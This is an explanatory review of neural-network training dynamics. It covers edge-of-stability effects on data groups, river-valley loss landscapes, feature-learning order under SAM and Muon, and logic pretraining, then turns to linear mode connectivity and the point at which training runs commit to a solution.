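In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared-error loss and the full dataset at every step. At their learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 200. When the sharpness first reached this limit, the edge of stability, they split each run into two copies. One copy continued at 0.01 and stayed at the edge. The other continued at 0.005, which raised the limit to 400, so it left the edge until its sharpness had climbed to the new limit.

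Halving the learning rate also slows learning in general. To allow for this, Kwag and colleagues compared the copies at equal values of the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so that 1,000 steps at 0.01 count the same as 2,000 steps at 0.005. They followed four groups of 50 images:

| Group | Which images it contains | Where its loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | images close to the average for their class | away from the edge |
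| Boundary | images whose nearest neighbours are split almost evenly between cars and trucks | away from the edge |
| Input outliers | typical images pushed far away from the average of the other class | at the edge |
| Output outliers | typical images with the wrong label | at the edge |

Since the copies were identical until the split, the learning rate must have caused the difference. The effect was weaker when the split came well after the run reached the edge.

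Self-stabilisation suggests why the groups differ. At the edge, the oscillation pushes the run towards lower sharpness, which adds −(σ²/2)∇λ to its motion in the central flow. If ℓ_k is the average loss on group k, this push changes ℓ_k at a rate of

−(σ²/2) ∇ℓ_k · ∇λ

Training at the edge of stability therefore helps a group if the parameter changes that lower the sharpness also lower that group's loss. For example, if σ²/2 is 0.1 and the product ∇ℓ_k · ∇λ is 2 for one group and −1 for another, the push toward lower sharpness lowers the first group's loss by 0.2 per unit of time and raises the second's by 0.1.

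Kwag and colleagues mostly tracked a simpler quantity, (∇ℓ_k · q)², where q is the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It is large when a group's gradient is still large and points along q. This is only a proxy, because ∇λ points mostly in other directions. But when they calculated both quantities, the proxy identified the same leading group at 77 per cent of checkpoints, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

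### Alignment and persistence

The first condition for a group to benefit is that its gradient lines up with the sharpest direction. Shortly after the runs reached the edge of stability, the squared cosine between the two was 0.68 for input outliers and 0.47 for output outliers, but only 0.09 for boundary images and 0.02 for typical ones.

Kwag and colleagues tested whether alignment mattered, or only how unusual the images were, by moving each input outlier the same distance in its own random direction. The images were just as far from their class average, but their gradients no longer reinforced one another. The outlier group's value of (∇ℓ_k · q)² fell about tenfold, and the advantage of staying at the edge of stability largely disappeared.

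The second condition is that the gradient persists. Under squared-error loss, the input outliers kept large errors, and so large gradients, throughout training. Under cross-entropy, an image's gradient fades as the network becomes confident of the image's label. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's output has size 0.01. For a mislabelled image whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.01, the slope has size 0.99. When Kwag and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, the input outliers stayed aligned with the sharpest direction but lost their advantage, and only the mislabelled images gained from the edge. This control is less clean than the first because it changes the loss on every image, while the random directions altered only 50 images.

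The edge of stability also affected which group was aligned with the sharpest direction next. In the copy that stayed at the edge, the input outliers became less aligned with that direction as the network learned them, and the boundary images became more aligned with it. In the other copy, the outliers stayed aligned until the sharpness reached the new limit.

Which images benefit depends on the dataset. For cats and dogs, the boundary images were the furthest from their class averages, and they gained most from training at the edge. When Kwag and colleagues moved the input outliers more than three times as far out, those outliers again gained most. Unaltered images showed the same pattern more weakly. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at the edge.

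The trade-off also appeared in small convolutional networks, with momentum, and with minibatches of 128 images, although different groups benefited most in different settings. Kwag and colleagues didn't test Adam. On small ImageNet images, training at the edge of stability helped input outliers when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better away from the edge. With more classes, several sharp directions compete, and training reaches the edge later, after the network has fitted the outliers. The experiments are good evidence that the stability limit can change what a small classifier learns first, but they give little reason to expect the same trade-off in a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

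### The river-valley picture

Warmup-stable-decay, a common schedule for training language models, warms up the learning rate, holds it constant and then decays it. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) describes the loss as typically falling slowly during the constant phase and then sharply during the decay.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this curve by picturing the loss landscape as a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. The river is a path along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. At a high learning rate, minibatch noise makes the run bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss high, but the run also moves quickly down the valley. When the learning rate drops, the run settles onto the floor, and the loss falls to reflect the progress already made.

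A simple example is the loss L(x, y) = ½x² − 0.1y, whose floor is the line x = 0. Suppose that noise with a variance of 40 affects the gradient in the x direction only, and that two runs start at (0, 0) with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01:

| | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the floor after 500 steps | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Average extra loss from bouncing | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Average total loss | 0.55 | 0.05 |
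| Average total loss after 200 more steps, both at 0.01 | −0.40 | 0.03 |

After 500 steps, the run with the higher learning rate looks much worse, although it has travelled ten times as far. Lowering its learning rate reveals this progress.

Wen and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate follows a curved river. Their proof for training with minibatch noise assumes that the river is straight and that the noise acts only in the steep directions. Their definition of a river valley also requires the loss to curve steeply upward in every direction but one, whereas real networks have many nearly flat directions. They propose a version with a wider floor but haven't proved the same results for it.

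As a check, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model was trained and its loss was measured along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite walls of a valley. Between the start and end of a phase in which the learning rate decayed, the loss fell smoothly.

Later work supports the division into steep and flat directions. *AMUSE* (2026) cites experiments by Belloni and others in which updates restricted to the steepest directions did not reduce the training loss, while updates restricted to the remaining directions still worked. *Through the River* (2025) cites evidence that removing the steep part of each update doesn't slow learning. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) finds that when the river is very flat and turns slowly,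 momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate, and reports language model experiments consistent with this.

### Predictable and unpredictable tokens

Wen and colleagues also suggest that tokens the context almost determines, such as facts, contribute to the flat directions of the loss landscape, and that tokens with many plausible alternatives create the steep ones. If so, a high learning rate would favour learning the predictable tokens, and the final decay in the learning rate would favour learning the unpredictable ones.

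They illustrate this with a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The model has separate parameters for each city. If p_j is the frequency of name j in a city, the curvatures for that city at the minimum add up to

1 − Σ p_j²

With ten equally common names, this value is 0.9. If one name has a frequency of 99 per cent, the value is about 0.02, so the landscape is about 45 times flatter for that city.

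However, the formula describes the landscape only after the model has learned the names. Before then, the curvature depends on the model's predicted probabilities, not on the true frequencies. An untrained model that gives all ten names equal probability has a total curvature of 0.9 for every city, however predictable its names are. The loss is therefore flat for a predictable city partly because the model has learned it, and this flatness can't explain why the model began to learn that city early.

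Wen and colleagues tested the idea in a real network by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences about the cities' residents, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay helped more on cities with less predictable names (rank correlation 0.39) and left the loss on predictable cities slightly higher than the constant rate did. This fits the prediction, but the correlation is modest and the sentences are artificial. The later studies of steep and flat directions don't establish whether the steep ones correspond to unpredictable tokens in ordinary text.

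Kwag and colleagues' result involves a different mechanism from the river-valley picture, although the two also seem to disagree about the learning rate. In the toy language, what the model learns along the steep directions benefits from a lower learning rate, while in Kwag and colleagues' experiments the outliers aligned with the sharpest direction benefited from a higher one. Those outliers gained from a push that exists only because the sharpness varies from place to place. Wen and colleagues assume that this variation is small and attribute the bouncing to minibatch noise, which Kwag and colleagues' main experiments didn't have. Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same run.

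### Weak features first under sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation can reverse the order in which a simple network learns its features. At each step, it moves a short distance h uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analysed this in a two-layer diagonal linear network, where each input has its own unit. The analysis used a classification loss and a single training example, whose input values are the feature strengths s.

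When both layers start with the same small positive weights, ordinary gradient descent makes a feature grow at a rate of 2s, so the strongest grows fastest. (This measures time in units that remove a factor common to all the features.) Under sharpness-aware minimisation, the rate is

2s(1 − hs/G)

where G is the size of the gradient without the common factor. The uphill step shrinks the weights of strong features most, which reduces the gradients those features receive. The rate is highest for a feature of strength G/(2h), and G is small when the weights are small. As the network's weights grow, the fastest-growing feature therefore changes from a weak one to a stronger one.

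When G is three times h, a feature of strength 3 has a growth rate of 0 and a feature of strength 1 has a rate of 1.33. When G has risen to ten times h, the rates are 4.2 and 1.8, and the stronger feature can catch up. In one of Moon and colleagues' simulations, the five features each became the largest in turn, from weakest to strongest. The loss stayed on a plateau while the weak features grew, then fell quickly once the network shifted to the strong ones.

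Under gradient descent, smaller initial weights make the network learn features more strictly in order from strongest to weakest. Under sharpness-aware minimisation, very small initial weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. With intermediate weights, it learns weaker features first, and with large weights, the strongest feature leads from the start.

Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero and the relative sizes of the features settle, the network ends up with the same relative sizes as under gradient descent. The two optimisers can therefore reach the same solution on the same landscape but learn the features in opposite orders. The order depends on depth for both optimisers. In a single-layer network trained on one example, they follow the same path.

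There is less evidence from ordinary networks. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, heat maps showed that sharpness-aware minimisation gave more weight to faint background pixels than gradient descent did. That agrees with the theory but doesn't show the whole sequence from weak to strong features.

### Muon learns strong and weak modes together

Muon removes the strong-first order in a different way, because its steps don't shrink near a saddle point as gradient descent's do. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how this affects a simplified Muon without momentum.

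In a two-layer linear network with aligned weights, each layer's strength in every unfinished mode grows at the same constant rate. If both layers start near zero, each has a strength of about t at time t. The learned strength of a mode is the product of the two, about t², so a mode of strength s is complete at about t = √s. A mode of strength 1 finishes at about t = 1, and a mode of strength 3 at about t = 1.73. The two modes grow together until the weaker one finishes, and the loss has none of the plateaus that gradient descent produces.

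Gradient descent also learns the heads of a simplified attention layer one at a time, whereas simplified Muon learns them all together. The proof assumes that the initial weights already line up with the principal directions of the inputs.

To test the idea in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the label, so the network could use either the digit or the pixel. Trained with SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for longer. Trained with Muon, it started using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the digit. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the SGD network learned the pixel first, and the Muon network did better on images without the pixel. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps only if that feature generalises.

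Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a shared rule. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon couldn't. Making the weights learn in stages helped Muon, but presenting the data in stages didn't. This suggests that the order of learning affected the final solution, at least in these small tasks.

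Dragutinović and colleagues didn't test large models, and their main comparison is with SGD, which nobody can yet use reliably at that scale. Their results don't show how a language model's order of learning would change if developers replaced Adam with Muon.

### Training on formal logic before English

Changing the data a model sees first can speed up its later learning, even when the later data stays the same. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter language model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations. The model was given some premises, the steps so far and a goal, and had to write the next step, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. The researchers then replaced the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages.

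They tracked 17 of Liu and colleagues' short skill tasks. The model with the logic stage reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model without it. The size of that lead is uncertain, because the model without the logic stage finished at only 77.3 per cent, so its average must have crossed 80 per cent and then fallen back. The final scores give a clearer comparison:

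| First stage | Final average accuracy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.074 |
| Formal languages, such as matching brackets | 80.3% | 11.074 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 76.8% | 11.088 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the losses differ by only about 0.01. The models that began with derivations and those that began with formal languages ended with the same perplexity, but their accuracy differed by seven percentage points. Extra training on symbolic data in general doesn't explain the gain either, since the algorithmic stage was about as long and didn't improve the final average.

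Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one model reached 80 per cent, which may favour the best model. They also did only one full training run per condition. The gains were largest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. These averages show that the model learned the skills faster, but not whether it learned them in a different order.

All four models had the same architecture and English data, so they trained on the same loss landscape in the second stage. The first stage could affect the second only by changing its starting point. The logic-trained model's activations also had a lower effective rank through much of the English training. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure curvature or degeneracy, so it is unclear which property of the starting point made the skills easier to learn.

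## When a training run becomes committed to a solution

Early in training, a slightly different starting point or order of examples can lead a network to a different region of the loss landscape. Later, a difference that small no longer changes which region the network reaches. The run becomes committed to a region at some point between these two stages.

The two-parameter network has two separate zero-loss valleys, one where u and v are both positive and one where both are negative. A run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) ends in the positive valley, but if you subtract 0.02 from both parameters at the start, it ends in the negative one. After 24 steps, both parameters are close to 0.1, and subtracting 0.02 no longer changes where the run ends. The run is now committed for pushes of that size, although it is still on the initial plateau.

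The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 0.5. This rise in loss between two solutions is called a barrier. Both solutions compute the same function, because (−1) × (−1) = 1, so a barrier alone doesn't show that two networks have learned different things.

### The branching test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, look for the point of commitment by copying a network partway through training:

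1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies, with the examples in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks.
4. Subtract the average error of the two networks from the highest error on the line.

If the result is below 2 percentage points, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and the outcome no longer depends on the random choices made after step k. Measured on test images, the barrier disappeared at these points:

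| Network | Dataset | Earliest k with no barrier | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. On training images, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50, and for Inception-v3 it was still there at every step they tested.

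For both CIFAR-10 networks, the barriers depended on the network's state at step k, not on how much training remained. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so Frankle and colleagues gave the copies a full-length training run with the learning rate schedule restarted. The barriers were the same as before.

The CIFAR-10 networks became committed to a solution while they still had a lot to learn. In Belrose and colleagues' experiments, one type of CIFAR-10 classifier still relied heavily on means and covariances after 1.6 per cent of training. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different networks and settings.

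### Commitment depends on the size of the disturbance

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the random differences from the branching test. They trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, but slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen step. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier by the end of training. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

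The moment a training run becomes committed to a solution therefore depends on the perturbation. At a given step, reshuffling the data may no longer change which solution the network reaches, even though a larger perturbation still could.

A longer warmup, larger batches, and a wider and shallower network made the outcome less sensitive to changes, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Combining the wide network with a warmup ten times as long didn't remove the barriers caused by changes made at the start.

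Fine-tuning, or training a pretrained network further on a new task, is usually much less sensitive. But more pretraining didn't always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. They suspect the model had overfitted its pretraining data.

### Curved paths around the barrier

Two networks can lie in the same valley even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier, as with the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) looked for paths around such barriers, using two straight segments joined at a bend. They fixed the ends at two separately trained networks and adjusted the bend. At each step, their algorithm picked a random point on the path, calculated the gradient of the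 loss there, and moved the bend to lower the loss at that point.

On CIFAR-10, the highest test error on the straight line between two networks was 90 per cent for VGG-16, 80 per cent for a 158-layer ResNet and 66 per cent for a wide ResNet. Along a path with one well-placed bend, the training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. There are many such paths. For one pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart, two searches found bends 29.6 units apart.

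In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) found similar paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the line and repeatedly moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it couldn't slide towards either end. They added networks wherever the loss between neighbours was unexpectedly high. They conjecture that all the low-loss parameter settings form one connected region.

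The networks in this region don't all compute the same function. Among the ResNets and DenseNets that Draxler and colleagues connected, any two shared at most 70 per cent of their mistakes. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it. When the second network was 40 per cent of the way along, the average was as accurate as one made from the two separately trained networks at the ends. Moving along these valleys therefore changes a network's predictions, unlike moving along the valley in the two-parameter example.

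Training wouldn't necessarily follow a low-loss path between two networks. Both methods for finding such a path must be given its end point, whereas an optimiser only has the gradient at its current position. The choice of optimiser also affects the height of the loss barriers between solutions. On small MNIST networks, Yu and Morozov found lower barriers between SGD solutions than between solutions from a curvature-based method, even when they stopped both early to get good test performance.

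### Matching the hidden units

Some barriers exist only because two networks have the same hidden units in a different order. Suppose network A computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), using its first unit for x₁ and its second for x₂, and network B does the reverse. Halfway between them, both units have incoming weights of ½ and ½, so the output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For the input (1, −1), A and B both give 1, but the halfway network gives 0. Swapping B's units makes its weights identical to A's, so the barrier disappears.

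In 2021, Entezari and others conjectured that differences in the order of neurons explain nearly all barriers between SGD solutions in wide enough networks. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture formally, saying that each network has one reordering that connects it to every other solution in a large set. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this from a weaker property, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. Connecting networks one pair at a time is evidence only for the weaker property.

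*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced methods for finding the reordering. The fastest reorders the units in one layer at a time to make the layer's weights as similar as possible to the other network's, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes. These methods removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reduced the barrier but didn't remove it.

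In small fully connected networks, the loss barrier that remained between two runs after matching their units was high at the start of training and shrank gradually. Runs that start from different random weights can therefore become more alike, after accounting for the order of their units, even while their raw parameters stay far apart.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD doesn't seem to find such solutions, so connectivity after matching depends on the training method as well as the landscape.

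Other results make it less clear how much of the barrier comes from the order of units:

- Matching didn't reduce the barriers at all in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, where the copies started almost identical. They think the copies had learned different functions, though they can't rule out a better reordering.
- *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger loss of performance after merging networks than Ainsworth and colleagues did.
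- Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that widening networks makes linear connectivity much more likely in itself. In their explanation, the merged network gives the same output as an average of the two originals, so the originals could be connected without having matching units.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Some barriers do separate networks that have learned different features. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final layer.

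A model can often get this task right by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor". Models that misclassified such pairs were linearly connected to one another, and so were models that classified them correctly, but there were loss barriers between the two groups. The barriers appeared on ordinary validation data, which was not designed to include such pairs.

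Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into two groups by the barriers between them. A model's group was a much better predictor than its sharpness of whether it used the word-overlap shortcut. The models that avoided this shortcut tended to make a different mistake, treating any complete phrase inside a sentence as true. From "Unless the train is late, we will arrive at noon", such a model might conclude that the train is late.

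On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, some models near the edge of the smaller group moved towards the larger one during fine-tuning. Models near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it, and longer training wouldn't have changed which cue they used. But the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary data, so the choice of cue may not be the only cause of the barrier between them.

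Lubana and others studied the same question in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022). *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) explains that they described a network's mechanisms by which input changes leave its predictions the same. For example, a classifier that ignores the background gives the same answer when the background changes. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), Lubana and others proved that two networks have dissimilar mechanisms if they can't be linearly connected. This can hold only after accounting for symmetries, as the barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) shows. The result also doesn't imply that connected networks have the same mechanisms.

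### Critical learning periods

Early data can have a lasting effect as well. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers first on defective data, such as blurred pictures, and then on normal data. If the switch came too late, the networks never fully recovered, even with continued training on good images. They called this sensitive phase a critical learning period, after similar periods in animal development. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same phenomenon in networks with no nonlinear functions between layers.

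A critical period may continue after the branching test finds that a network is committed. The test changes only the order of the images and how they are randomly altered, while blurring removes information from all of them. Based on Kwok and colleagues' results, a larger disturbance should be able to change the outcome later in training. Lasting damage also doesn't prove that a barrier separates the damaged network from a healthy one, because training could be too slow to repair the damage.

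### Variation between seeds in language models

The best evidence on how random seeds affect language-model pretraining comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Each seed set both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

The timing of learning was very similar across seeds. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000. Linear probes for properties such as parts of speech improved between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, then mostly levelled off. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. They had spikes in the loss and finished with unusually low accuracy.

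The models' individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. The early peak probably came from untrained models giving the same wrong default answer.

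After step 10,000, each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers but not to those of models trained with other seeds. You would expect this if the runs had committed to different solutions, but some of the disagreement could come from the models guessing on questions they couldn't answer.

Studies from 2026 also find that averages hide some of the variation:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average task scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, but a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test.
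- Cheng and colleagues measured how similar each layer's activations were to every other layer's in the same model. The pattern was nearly identical across three seeds, with a correlation above 0.99. It shows that the layers relate to one another in the same way, but the features in them could still differ.
- In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their seed diverged on noisy data. On clean data, none of 20 seeds did.

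None of these measurements shows whether the finished models are linearly connected. Testing this would require branching tests throughout pretraining, with the copies trained to completion, and for a language model, accounting for the extra symmetries of attention. We therefore do not yet know when a large language model becomes committed to a solution during pretraining.

### A stable order without a stable solution

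The PolyPythias runs learned on nearly the same schedule and still gave different answers, so a consistent order of learning doesn't imply a consistent final solution. The agreement that Liu and colleagues found between model families is also evidence only about order. Two models could both learn to compare sentences at step 10,000, one using word overlap and the other using grammar, and a test that can be solved with either cue would show them learning the skill at the same time.

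In Moon and colleagues' linear networks, gradient descent and sharpness-aware minimisation can learn features in opposite orders and still end with the same relative feature sizes. A branching test compares only the finished networks, so it would miss the difference in order. Kwag and colleagues, who split their runs at the edge of stability, could detect such a difference because they tracked the loss on each group of images during training.
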